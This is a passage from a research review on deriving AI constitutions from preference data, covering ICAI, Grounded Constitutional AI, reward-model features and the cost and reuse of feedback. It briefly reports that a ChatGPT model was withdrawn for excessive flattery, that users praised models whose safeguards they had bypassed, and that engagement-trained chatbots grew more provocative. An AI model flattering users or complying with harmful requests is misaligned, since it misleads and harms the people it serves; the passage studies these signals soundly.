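Movva and colleagues also compared their method with ICAI. On each of five datasets, they took the top ten features or principles from each method and counted how many predicted choices after controlling for length and the other items on the list. Their method scored 43 out of 50 and ICAI scored 28. When they put both lists in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21, although ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. ICAI's principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly with specifics, and ICAI missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena.

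ICAI also missed the preference for Markdown formatting there, although Findeis and colleagues had found a preference for numbered lists on the same platform in a larger search with ICAI. Some of ICAI's omissions may therefore be due to its short list, and a researcher with enough resources might run both methods.

### Features inside a reward model

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to make reward models easier to inspect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, train an autoencoder on a language model's internal activity as it reads general text, then build a reward model on top of it. The score for an answer is

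$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer and $w_i$ is a weight that the model learns from preference data. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. A developer who wants the reward model to care more about these can raise the feature's weight, and answers in which the feature is inactive keep their scores. Zhang and colleagues report that their model also outperformed conventional reward models.

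This gives developers some of the control that a constitution offers, but the features are harder to read than principles. There are tens of thousands of them, and their descriptions often name only a subject or a turn of phrase. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a similar model whose top features on a truthfulness test include "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". These features may help detect false answers, but they would not serve as principles in a constitution.

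### A fixed list of traits

*Feedback Forensics* can generate candidate traits with ICAI, but Findeis and colleagues compiled the list for their main experiments by hand from research on annotators' biases, online discussions of chatbots' personalities, and traits that automatic methods had already found.

A fixed list of criteria gives researchers numbers they can compare across datasets. If two researchers instead run ICAI on different datasets, one may get a principle about "clarity" and the other a principle about "conciseness", and they can't tell whether the annotators really differed. Researchers can also replace people's choices with a record of which model wrote each answer, to measure how a model differs from others. Findeis and colleagues think this could help developers notice unwanted changes in a model's personality, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw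 a ChatGPT model.

Testing a list of traits can't reveal any that are missing from it, and Findeis and colleagues accept that theirs is incomplete. Their scoring can also understate the effect of a trait that is on the list. On Chatbot Arena, refusing to answer had a strength of −0.05, weaker than the −0.09 for being more concise, but Movva and colleagues found that refusal had the largest effect of any feature on the same platform. The two studies used different samples and only Movva and colleagues controlled for length, but much of the difference probably comes from the formula for strength, which gives a low score to a trait that appears in few pairs even if people react to it strongly.

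### Checklists of reasoning errors

Problems in technical subjects have correct answers, so researchers can look for criteria without asking for anyone's preferences. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind ICAI to this case. The method starts with a model's written reasoning on problems it got wrong. A language model reduces the reasoning to the steps that affected the final answer, since models often explore ideas and then drop them. It then compares these steps with the correct solution and describes the mistakes.

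Each mistake becomes an item in a rubric, with a short description, a keyword, and details of how to recognise it. The rubrics for coding, mathematics and chemical engineering each have about 250 items. To check a new piece of reasoning, a judge model picks the relevant keywords, reads only the items filed under them, and marks the reasoning as wrong if any item applies.

Weir and colleagues report that rubrics improved the judge's accuracy at spotting faulty reasoning by up to 11.6%. They then trained a small model using the judge's verdicts as rewards. Its accuracy on difficult problems was up to 45% higher than with rewards from a judge that had no rubric. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained directly on correct answers, with fewer than 20% as many correct answers.

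Under the strict marking rule, one wrongly applied item is enough to reject sound reasoning. If a judge checked all 250 items and wrongly applied each one 0.2% of the time, with independent errors, it would reject about 39% of sound reasoning, since 1 − 0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39. Filtering by keyword lowers this risk by reducing the number of items, but a judge that overlooks a keyword also misses every item filed under it. The rubric contains only mistakes from the training examples, so it may need updating for a newer model that makes different ones.

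### Rules and descriptions

These methods require different decisions from the person using them, and each has its own blind spots.

| Method | The user must decide | It can miss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of whole pairs | How to embed and group the pairs | Preferences that cut across topics | Rules that follow topics |
| General rules, central picks | How general the rules should be | Rules for particular circumstances | Rules |
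| Persona debate | Which viewpoints to include | Reasons that no persona raises | Rules |
| Sparse autoencoder on answers | How many features to learn and what to control for | Factual correctness, and preferences that depend on the prompt | Descriptions with measured effects |
| Fixed list of traits | The traits | Anything not on the list | Scores |
| Error rubric | The subject, and a source of correct answers | Mistakes absent from the examples | A checklist |

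Seemingly technical decisions, such as the number of features, can change the result a good deal. Movva and colleagues' method found 24 distinct features in the Community Alignment dataset when the number was set to 32, and 72 when it was set to 128.

A rule and a description differ partly in wording. Putting "Select the response that" in front of a description makes it read as a rule, and ICAI's prompts do this from the start. Weir and colleagues can use their checklist directly because a correct answer settles what counts as a mistake. With preferences, someone has to decide whether a model should follow the pattern in the data.

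Movva and colleagues read pairs of Chatbot Arena responses in which one model had refused. They found that many of the refused requests were toxic and that people had voted for the model that complied. A chatbot following a rule based on these votes would comply too. The analysis could only locate the votes, so the researchers had to decide whether to overrule them. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests.

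## Adding annotators' reasons and stated values

Movva and colleagues used annotators' written explanations only to check features they had already found. In January 2026, Bell and colleagues at Duke University published Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), an extension of ICAI that uses such explanations to write the principles. GCAI also adds principles from a survey in which people described how they wanted AI to behave.

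### Two problems with relying on choices

Bell and colleagues first argue that a single choice fits many reasons, some of which may conflict. In the flurk example, the preferred answer's length would explain the choice just as well as its considerate tone would, but would lead to a different rule. *Democratic ICAI* starts from the same problem, but has a language model generate competing reasons, whereas GCAI uses the reasons people wrote.

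The second argument is that people's reactions seldom bring up rules a model already follows, or rare but serious harms. Bell and colleagues call a principle contextual if it comes from people's reactions to particular answers, and general if it comes from what they hope or fear AI will do. Contextual principles depend on which questions people asked and which models answered. A rule that all the models follow rarely distinguishes one answer from another. In *Duke Researcher Advances New Approaches to Making AI Safer and More Accountable*, an article from Duke's Society-Centered AI initiative, Brandon Fain, one of the researchers, says that ethical AI has to include what people think is right in general, as well as what they like from moment to moment.

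General principles have a different weakness, which is that people write them without seeing any answers. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants kept revising their criteria once they had real outputs to grade.

### What people mention

To test the second argument, Bell and colleagues compared the reasons in HelpSteer2 with the survey statements in PRISM. They chose a few keywords for each theme, such as "bias" and "equity" for fairness, and counted the texts that contained at least one.

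| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Fairness came up about 16 times as often in PRISM, and safety about four times as often. This is what the argument predicts, but the way Nvidia collected the HelpSteer2 reasons could also explain it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset excludes harmful content, illegal activities, profanity and stereotyping, so its annotators had few occasions to write about safety or fairness, however the models would have behaved. They were also told to judge answers first by whether they followed the user's instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity. PRISM's survey asked people directly what principles an AI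 should follow, which invites words such as "unbiased".

The keyword counts are also crude. Keywords for factual accuracy matched a quarter of the HelpSteer2 reasons, but when Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify a similar set, it labelled 61.4% as discussing correctness or completeness. Some keywords are ambiguous. For example, "kind" counts towards tone, so a PRISM participant who wanted no "harmful content of any kind" would be counted as mentioning tone.

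Longer texts are also more likely to contain a keyword. The reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the same series, average 215 characters, less than half the 483 in HelpSteer2. Its researchers say this is why a smaller share of the reasons mention each quality they looked for. Bell and colleagues didn't adjust for length. The gap in fairness is probably too large for any of this to reverse, but the exact ratios don't mean much.

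The annotators' instructions affect the principles as well as the counts. In one example from the guidelines, a user requests a five-day surfing itinerary in Portugal, and annotators should check that the answer contains an itinerary, lasts five days, and includes plenty of surfing. If the woman planning her Lisbon trip had asked for an itinerary, an annotator following this advice would probably have preferred the hour-by-hour plan to the reply that asked about her interests. The annotator's written reason would have been sincere, and it would also have reflected Nvidia's priorities. The woman might have disagreed with it, since these annotators were contractors judging answers to other people's questions.

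### From reasons to contextual principles

GCAI uses separate procedures for annotators' reasons and their stated values. To produce contextual principles, Bell and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a prompt, two answers and an annotator's reasons from HelpSteer2, and asked it to restate the reasons as general principles.

In one example, a user wanted the chatbot to explain a topic in depth but hadn't named the topic. Both answers asked for it, and the preferred answer also promised plain language, analogies and a summary at the end. The annotator wrote that this answer offered a more structured and detailed plan. GPT-4.1 mini turned the comment into two principles, one about providing a clear and detailed outline and the other about using structured, specific information. Neither principle mentions that the annotator was praising an outline for a long explanation. GCAI starts from better evidence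 than ICAI, but like ConstitutionMaker, it still relies on a model to decide how broad a rule should be.

The researchers then grouped similar principles using hierarchical clustering. They set how similar two principles had to be to share a cluster, so an unusual principle could stay on its own. This produced 622 clusters. ICAI, by contrast, fixes the number of clusters in advance.

At this step, ICAI picks one principle at random from each cluster. GCAI instead takes the five principles closest to the cluster's centre and has GPT-4.1 summarise them as one principle. When the researchers summarised whole clusters, the large ones sometimes produced long principles that merely listed everything in them.

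As in ICAI, a language model then applies each principle to the recorded pairs. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct choices}}{\text{relevant pairs} + \alpha}$$

where Bell and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 9. Adding 9 has the same effect as assuming that the principle also got nine imaginary pairs wrong. Without this adjustment, a principle that was right on all eight of its pairs would have a perfect score and rank above one that was right on 130 out of 200. With it, the first scores 8/17, or about 0.47, and the second scores 130/209, or about 0.62.

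The penalty shrinks quickly as a principle applies to more pairs. A principle with a perfect record on 15 pairs would score 15/24, or 0.625, slightly more than the principle with 130 correct choices. ICAI's default threshold would discard the 15-pair principle from any dataset of more than 150 pairs. Rare principles, such as those about safety, can therefore score well under GCAI when ICAI would discard them. However, Bell and colleagues say they set $\alpha$ to 9 in proportion to the size of their dataset. If researchers raised $\alpha$ to 90 for a dataset ten times as large, the same 15 correct choices would score 15/105, or 0.14.

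The formula can also favour a principle that predicts no better than chance. One that applied to 1,000 pairs and was right on 500 would score 500/1,009, or just under 0.50, which is higher than the score of the principle that was right on all eight of its pairs. ICAI's ranking gives such a principle zero, because its correct and incorrect votes cancel out.

Annotators' reasons determine which candidate principles GCAI considers, but they play no part in this score, which measures how well each candidate predicts choices. If hundreds of annotators said they valued a friendly tone, but the voting model often differed from them on which answer was friendlier, that principle could still score lower than one that few of them had mentioned.

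### From statements to general principles

GPT-4.1 first splits each PRISM statement into separate principles, and it can omit part of the statement when it does. Bell and colleagues give the example of a four-sentence statement that ends by saying the AI should always be respectful. The model produced three principles from it, about friendliness, unethical answers and remembering what the user likes, and none of them mentions respect.

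The researchers grouped these principles using proportionally fair clustering, which Fain and others proposed in 2019. An ordinary clustering method is designed to keep the total distance between points and their cluster centres low. It may therefore give one eccentric statement its own cluster, because it is far from everything else, and put two sizeable groups together in another.

Proportional fairness instead guarantees representation to any group that is large and similar enough. With $n$ principles and $k$ cluster centres, an equal share is $n/k$ principles per centre. A set of centres $X$ is fair if there is no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ principles, and no other possible centre $y$, for which

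$$d(i, y) < d(i, X) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

Here $d(i, y)$ is the distance from principle $i$ to $y$, and $d(i, X)$ is its distance to the nearest centre in $X$. If such a group existed, every principle in it would be closer to $y$ than to any centre in $X$, so there would be a fair objection to $X$.

Bell and colleagues chose $k$ so that each cluster should represent at least three principles. Suppose three participants asked for more attention to users with dyslexia, and the nearest cluster centre was a general principle about clarity. If a centre about dyslexia would be closer to all three requests, those participants would be entitled to one. The researchers didn't use this method for the HelpSteer2 reasons because annotators could respond only to the prompts they were given, which may not have covered their most serious concerns.

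However, the entitlement belongs to principles rather than people, so someone whose statement splits into six principles has more influence than someone who asked for one thing.

GCAI can't score general principles by how well they predict choices, since PRISM's survey statements don't refer to any particular answers. It ranks each cluster $C$ by the mean squared distance of its members from their average:

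$$\text{MSD}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \lVert x_i - \mu_C \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of principle $i$ and $\mu_C$ is the average embedding in the cluster. A low value means the members are alike, and Bell and colleagues treat this as a rough sign of consensus. After merging near-duplicates, they keep the clusters with the lowest values.

This ranking measures how similarly people phrased a principle more than how many people wanted it. Three participants who all wrote "AI should be polite" would form a tighter cluster than 200 who each worded a worry about privacy differently. The ranking also undoes much of the fairness of the previous step. Proportional clustering may give the three people concerned about dyslexia their own cluster, but only five clusters contribute to the final list.

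### The two constitutions

Bell and colleagues built a ten-principle constitution from the top five principles of each kind. For comparison, they ran Findeis and colleagues' ICAI on the same HelpSteer2 choices, without the written reasons. They used the same model to propose principles, set the number of clusters to 622, and also had ICAI produce ten principles. This table gives both lists in shortened form, in no particular order.

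| GCAI | ICAI |
|---|---|
| Avoid false or harmful information | Answer the question comprehensively and clearly |
| Be impartial and uphold ethical standards | Keep a clear, focused structure |
| Give factual, accurate information | Be polite and informative without oversimplifying |
| Be friendly, kind and respectful | Use paragraphs and elaboration |
| Show intelligence and knowledge | Give a detailed, well-explained answer |
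| Tell users about available options | Understand and elaborate on the user's intent |
| Follow the requested style and character | Answer the specific request directly |
| Give clear, step-by-step instructions | Give helpful, relevant information |
| Prefer natural expression to rigid structure | Use engaging, explanatory language |
| Represent subjects accurately and in a balanced way | Give detailed content about the topic |

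Bell and colleagues don't label the source of each GCAI principle, but the first five in the table read like survey statements and the other five like comments on particular answers. ICAI's list has no principle about harm, fairness or accuracy, and about half of its principles are requests for detail or elaboration in slightly different words.

The absence of accuracy is surprising, since most of the HelpSteer2 reasons discuss correctness or completeness. A method that uses those reasons should pick up accuracy, so GCAI's principle about factual information may count in its favour. But the principle may instead have come from the PRISM statements, a third of which also mention accuracy.

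### What people thought of them

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 US adults online and randomly assigned them to one of two surveys. In the first, 51 people saw both constitutions side by side and said which they preferred. GCAI's win rates exclude anyone who expressed no preference, but the last column includes them.

| Question | GCAI | ICAI | Tie | GCAI, ties left out | GCAI, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
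| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% | 84% |
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Better for governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% | 78% |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% | 50% |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% | 49% |

Participants clearly preferred GCAI on the first three questions. On the last two, only about half chose it, because nearly a third saw no difference. Those who did choose still favoured GCAI by more than chance would easily explain (p is about 0.01 for coherence and 0.02 for acceptability in a simple sign test). But Duke's Society-Centered AI initiative overstates the result when it writes that participants "consistently" rated GCAI's constitutions as more coherent. The survey also tested only one constitution from each method. Findeis and colleagues got quite different lists when they ran ICAI repeatedly, so another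 run might have included a principle about accuracy.

Participants explained their choices in a sentence or two. Factual accuracy came up most often, in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preference. One person wrote that misinformation was already a major problem in the US and that only GCAI's list addressed it. Bell and colleagues also report that all 70 responses mentioning safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI, but their counts for those three themes add up to only 48 across both questions, so the 70 seems to be a mistake. In half of the 20 responses that favoured ICAI, participants expected it to produce more direct answers.

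The second survey gave a different result. In it, 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, on a five-point scale. They said whether they agreed with each principle and whether it suited AI for the general public, then rated it on seven qualities, such as clarity and fairness. There were 20 principles in total, so each received about 15 sets of ratings.

ICAI's principles had the higher average on every question, although most of the differences were small. Bell and colleagues report no significant difference in agreement, in suitability for the public, or on six of the seven qualities, but their results table supports that for only five of the qualities. GCAI's average was lower by 0.250 ± 0.180 for fairness and by 0.180 ± 0.170 for faithfulness, which here means resistance to distortion or misuse. Both intervals exclude zero, although the one for faithfulness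 does so narrowly.

Two tables in the appendix also disagree about which constitution six of the 20 principles belong to. Simple averages favour ICAI on fairness and faithfulness whichever labels are right, but the narrow result for faithfulness may not hold after a correction.

Bell and colleagues conclude that the combination of principles in a constitution affects whether people approve of it. A more specific explanation is that people can't see what is missing from a list when they read one principle at a time. Hardly anyone objects to "Directly answer the user's specific request", which received the highest overall score of all 20 principles. A list of ten such principles looks inadequate only when compared with one that also mentions harm and bias. Developers who ask people to approve principles one by one could therefore end up with a list of individually popular principles that omits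 something important.

### Models trained on the two constitutions

To test whether the constitutions affected behaviour, the researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model. Their main change to Constitutional AI was to replace the reward model with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chatbot directly to make it more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. The training prompts came from ALERT, a collection of requests meant to provoke unsafe answers. A model revised its answers to 2,000 of these prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini then compared pairs of answers to another 4,000, using one randomly chosen principle each time.

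The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (62.4% for GCAI and 62.1% for ICAI) and on a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). When a question in the bias test gave too little information to answer, each model correctly responded that it couldn't be answered less than 8% of the time.

They differed much more on 100 prompts from ALERT. The researchers read the answers and recorded the themes in each.

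| Theme | GCAI model | ICAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Encourages ethical behaviour | 42% | 16% |
| Makes harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Contains misinformation | 0% | 7% |
| Contains discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

The training procedure may explain the gap. If a prompt asks how to commit fraud and the judge model applies ICAI's principle about detailed, informative content, the answer with more useful details about fraud fits the principle better, so training makes such answers more likely. With GCAI's list, the judge model sometimes applies a principle against harm. Adding one handwritten principle about harm to ICAI's list might have closed much of the gap, but Bell and colleagues did not test this.

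The exact percentages depend on the researchers' judgments. Two researchers coded a sample of 32 answers and settled their disagreements, then researchers coded the rest individually. Bell and colleagues don't mention hiding which model had written each answer. Some labels were rather broad. When a user asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the ICAI model wrote about a rumour that the company would release a waterproof phone, and told readers the rumour was false. The researchers recorded this as both misinformation and a harmful or violent suggestion. Sometimes the models gave identical answers, as when they refused to write a false story to ruin Scarlett Johansson's reputation.

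### Did the written reasons help?

GCAI differs from ICAI in several ways at once. It uses annotators' reasons, takes half of its principles from a second dataset, clusters principles differently, summarises clusters instead of sampling from them, and scores the results with another formula. An ablation, which removes one component at a time, could show which of these differences matter, but Bell and colleagues don't report one.

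Two more constitutions would have made it much easier to separate the effect of the annotators' reasons from that of the PRISM principles. One would add the annotators' reasons to ICAI's method and use nothing from PRISM. The other would combine five ordinary ICAI principles with the five general principles from PRISM. If people liked the second as much as GCAI's constitution, the written reasons would have added little to its appeal.

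The survey statements are probably the main cause. Participants who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness all favoured GCAI, and the principles about these subjects look like the ones from PRISM. The trained models also differ on harm and discrimination, which HelpSteer2's annotators seldom mention in their reasons. The study therefore gives fairly good support for adding people's stated values to a constitution, but almost none for the claim that annotators' reasons improve the contextual half.

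Wang and colleagues used the same reasons in training models to choose the better of two answers. Some of the models learned to write out the annotator's reasons before choosing. The best version with full reasons scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, while a version that learned only which answer won scored 90.0. The researchers suspect that a model can work out why an answer is better more effectively on its own than by following people's explanations. They also warn that their dataset was small and that more structured reasons might have worked better.

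This result is only about predicting choices. Bell and colleagues also claim that reasons make the principles more faithful to what annotators had in mind. That is plausible, but written reasons aren't always reliable, since Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made. A direct test would show annotators the principles each method derived from their choices and ask which came closer to what they meant.

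### A candidate constitution

Bell and colleagues describe GCAI's output as a candidate constitution that people still need to discuss and ratify. They warn against treating its scores as votes, because the scores are far removed from anything people said and apply to principles that none of the people consulted have seen. Before using such a constitution, developers should check that it reflects the values of the people it will affect by asking them. GCAI has no procedure for this, and the researchers leave it to future work. They also intend developers to collect reasons and general values from the same population, whereas their study combined Nvidia's annotators with PRISM's participants.

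Their surveys don't amount to ratification either. Participants could say which of two lists they preferred or rate individual principles, but they couldn't remove or add principles. Collective Constitutional AI came closer, but its researchers reworded the statements after the vote, so ratification would have required a second vote on the final text.

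## The cost of new feedback and of reused data

A second vote on the public's constitution would have meant recruiting about 1,000 people again. The main practical reason to reuse old data is to avoid that sort of expense, since somebody else has already paid for the choices and a language model can do most of the remaining work. But most of this research needs only enough of people's time to be fairly cheap, and old data has drawbacks that aren't financial.

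### Paying people for their time

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that they paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 each. The total for all 1,500 participants would be £15,750, though it was probably a little lower because Findeis and colleagues count only 1,396 people in the conversations. Participants produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, so the cost was about £2 per conversation or 23p per answer, including the survey responses.

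Besides making the payments, the researchers built an interface, ran 21 models and obtained ethics approval for both stages. They set up 33 separate recruitment studies to stop a few countries from dominating the sample outside the UK and US.

Pay on Prolific, the website used to recruit participants, is still roughly the same. Survey participants in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) received about £8.36 an hour, and those in *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) averaged £13.20. At those rates, PRISM's 1,750 hours would cost between £14,600 and £23,100.

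Researchers who pay for new feedback can't fully control the hourly rate or how many responses they can use. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025) describes a survey of 675 people that offered £2.25 for an estimated 15 minutes. The median participant took 17.4 minutes, which reduced the pay from the planned £9 an hour to £7.75. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, the researchers paid participants regardless of how they did on three attention checks, but kept only the responses of those who passed at least two.

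Asking people what they want in general costs much less than having them talk to a chatbot. *Building the Ipseome* (2026) paid 611 people $1 each for a survey that took about six and a half minutes and included a written answer. At that rate, asking 1,000 people what they want from AI would cost about $1,000, and their answers would be enough material for the general half of a GCAI constitution.

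Participant payments for a consultation like Collective Constitutional AI might not be much higher. If its 1,002 participants had each spent 15 minutes at £9 an hour, the total would have been about £2,250. If moderators had spent two minutes on each of the 1,127 statements, that would have added about 38 hours at professional rates, not counting time spent merging or rewording statements. Both times are guesses, but they suggest that staff could easily cost as much as participants.

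### The price of one principle

Petridis and colleagues gave each participant a $25 gift card for an hour. With ConstitutionMaker, participants wrote an average of 6.78 principles in 20 minutes. Those 20 minutes cost $8.33, or about $1.20 per principle. By the same calculation, principles from the stripped-down version cost about $1.90 each.

The full cost was higher. The participants were industry professionals, for whom $25 is a token payment for an hour's work. At $100 an hour, each principle would have cost about $4.90, not counting the work of building the tool and running the sessions. Bad principles also cost as much as good ones, since the rule that made VacationBot ask only about budget took the same sort of effort as the others.

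A person customising her own chatbot spends time instead of money, about three minutes per principle. This may be worthwhile for her, since the chatbot improves straight away. A company that wants one constitution for everybody gets less for its money. If 1,000 users each spent 20 minutes with the tool, they would write nearly 6,800 principles for about $8,300, but many of these would mean the same thing. The company would then have to group and merge them, much as ICAI does.

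Some of this expense also recurs with each new model. For example, a rule to ask about interests before giving an itinerary corrects one model's habit of not asking. The next model may ask without being told, or it may have a new bad habit that no existing rule covers, and finding out takes another round of conversations. People's general wishes probably stay useful longer, because they don't refer to any model's answers.

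### Paying for computation

Extracting principles from existing preference data is cheap. Findeis and colleagues estimate that one ICAI run on their AlpacaEval sample cost $2.20 in fees to the model's provider, or 44 cents for each of the five principles. Repeating their main experiments, excluding PRISM and the larger tests, would cost about $52.30. They spent about three times as much because some runs failed and some experiments didn't fit into the paper.

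Clifford and colleagues report a bigger gap, with the results in their paper costing about $250 and the whole project about $1,500. A realistic budget for this work is probably several times the price of a successful run.

Testing principles accounts for most of the cost. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, a standard ICAI run sent a model about 100 requests to propose principles and 10,000 to apply them to pairs. A version that dropped weak candidates early used about 2,000 requests to find principles but only 5,000 to apply them.

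These figures allow an estimate for a larger search. When Findeis and colleagues looked for biases, they tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, which takes 400,000 votes. Suppose each request covers one pair and ten principles, so that the search needs 40,000 requests. Clifford and colleagues put the average request at roughly 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Across the six models they used, the average price was $0.68 per million input tokens and $3.27 per million output tokens. The cost in dollars is then

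$$40{,}000 \times \frac{500 \times 0.68 + 100 \times 3.27}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 27$$

The next table shows how this estimate changes with batch size and text length. The prices are averages over six models, so a single model could cost much more or less.

| Principles per request | Input tokens per request | Requests | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 40,000 | $27 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 40,000 | $67 |
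| 1 | 500 | 400,000 | $267 |

The last figure is a little high, since a reply with one vote would be shorter than a reply with ten. Even so, it is small compared with the cost of asking people. If each vote took a person ten seconds, 400,000 votes would take about 1,100 hours and cost £10,000 at £9 an hour.

Comparing the two prices makes sense only for deciding whether an answer fits a rule, the mechanical part of the job. A model can do that for a fraction of a cent. It can't supply the original choices, because its choices are evidence about the model rather than about what people prefer.

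### Old models and other people

Anyone can download these datasets, but some of their licences forbid commercial use. Findeis and colleagues list AlpacaEval and both releases of Chatbot Arena data under non-commercial Creative Commons licences. PRISM's licence allows commercial use with attribution, and HH-RLHF has the permissive MIT licence. A company that wanted to extract a constitution from Chatbot Arena for a product would need permission, or legal advice on whether the licence covers principles derived from the data.

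Cleaning also takes work, and some of it involves judgment, such as Movva and colleagues' decision to overrule votes against refusals.

The most serious drawback of reusing data is error, because the old choices come from particular people reacting to particular models. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023, and included 21 models partly to keep the data from becoming outdated. Using many models protects against the quirks of any single one, but not against faults that most models had in 2023.

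The researchers also told the models to keep every answer to 50 words or fewer, so that length would influence people's ratings less. The preference for longer answers that ICAI found in PRISM was therefore usually a preference for a short paragraph over something even shorter. Someone who prefers 50 words to 30 may not want 500. A developer who extracted a rule favouring detail from PRISM and gave it to a current chatbot would be applying it to a kind of answer that PRISM's participants never saw.

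People may have changed too. When they joined PRISM, 7% of participants used language models every day and 10% weren't familiar with them at all. Someone who now relies on a chatbot at work might care less about a friendly tone and more about whether it admits when it hasn't checked something, but the PRISM data can't show whether this is so.

It also matters whose choices the reused data records. PRISM's participants were born in an unusually broad range of 75 countries, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated. It also includes only English speakers. Findeis and colleagues' experiment on two groups from PRISM suggests that a constitution derived from the wrong people's preferences can be worse than none. The typical loss is probably smaller, because the researchers picked groups with unusual preferences.

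Collecting new feedback doesn't by itself make the sample representative. ConstitutionMaker's participants all worked at one technology company, which makes them less representative than PRISM's. The advantage of new feedback is that the developer can choose whom to ask and which model to show them.

### Feedback that users have already given

People often give chatbots feedback unprompted, for example by pointing out a mistake or rephrasing a question. Companies already have these conversations, so they can collect this feedback without recruiting anyone or interrupting their users.

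Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this feedback in two public collections, one from Chatbot Arena and the other called WildChat. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, so whoever ran the service was in effect paying for the data.

Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations, labelled every message after the user's first, and found that feedback was common. In WildChat, it appeared in the user's second message in 30 of 34 conversations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found much less feedback in the same collection. A language model sorted 10,000 follow-up messages and classed about 82% as expressing no explicit feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

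The two studies used different samples, but the gap is probably mainly due to what the researchers counted as feedback. Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing a question or asking for a missing detail as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues looked for messages that explicitly commented on the answer. If the woman planning her Lisbon trip replied to the itinerary with "what about restaurants?", Liu and colleagues would probably count this as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues might treat it as an ordinary question.

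Finding the feedback automatically is also hard. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o mini caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better. Peng and colleagues used a larger one, checked 200 of its labels by hand, and found few mistakes among the messages it had marked as praise or complaint.

Even a correctly identified user reaction can be a bad guide to how a model should behave. Liu and colleagues found that requests which led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised models for answering improper requests, sometimes to encourage a model whose safeguards they had already bypassed. Peng and colleagues noticed users complaining about correct refusals.

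Peng and colleagues had a model find these unjustified complaints and correct the labels. It changed only about 572 labels, in a dataset that ended up with 186,000 examples. Yet when the researchers trained a small reward model without these corrections, the share of test cases in which it rightly preferred a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The corrections also made the reward model worse on harmless requests, where it should have preferred the helpful answer. It did so 97.0% of the time without them and 72.0% with them. A few hundred labels therefore determined whether the reward model was too permissive or too cautious. A method that turned the raw complaints into principles might well produce a rule against refusing.

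Feedback inferred from users' behavior is riskier still. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes chatbots that learned from how long users kept talking. These chatbots tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because provoking people often gets a reply. Combining this signal with signs of joy in the user's messages cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

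Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o mini improve on answers that users had complained about, either by using the complaint or by answering the original question afresh. They then trained two small models on the results. Using the complaint led to better scores in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions, but worse scores in all four on longer and more complex questions. The researchers suggest that models trained this way may learn to guess unspoken wishes when they should follow clear instructions.

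Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Their reward models, trained without preference pairs, performed about as well overall as conventional ones. They also found that, between datasets of equal size, the one with ten times as many users produced a better model. Company logs cover far more users than a paid study could afford to recruit, which may be the logs' greatest advantage.

Neither study turned the feedback into principles. A developer could derive them with a prompt like the one for user logs described earlier, but the rules would reflect all of this noise, and the users would never see them. Liu and colleagues also warn that training on people's conversations can leak private information. A written rule could also leak it by describing a user's situation too closely.

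### Asking new people about old pairs

Another compromise is to keep the old pairs and collect reasons for only some of them. Suppose three people each look at 500 pairs and spend two minutes per pair choosing an answer and explaining their choice. That would take 50 hours in total and cost between £450 and £660 at the rates above.

The new annotators should make their choice before they see the recorded one. Otherwise they might justify the recorded choice, as Wu's participants justified answers they had rejected. Their reasons would explain only their own choices, but those choices would also help show whether the data has aged. AlpacaEval has four judgments for each pair, so researchers know how often its annotators disagreed with each other. If people today disagree with those annotators much more often, either tastes have changed or the new annotators are different kinds of people from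 the original ones.

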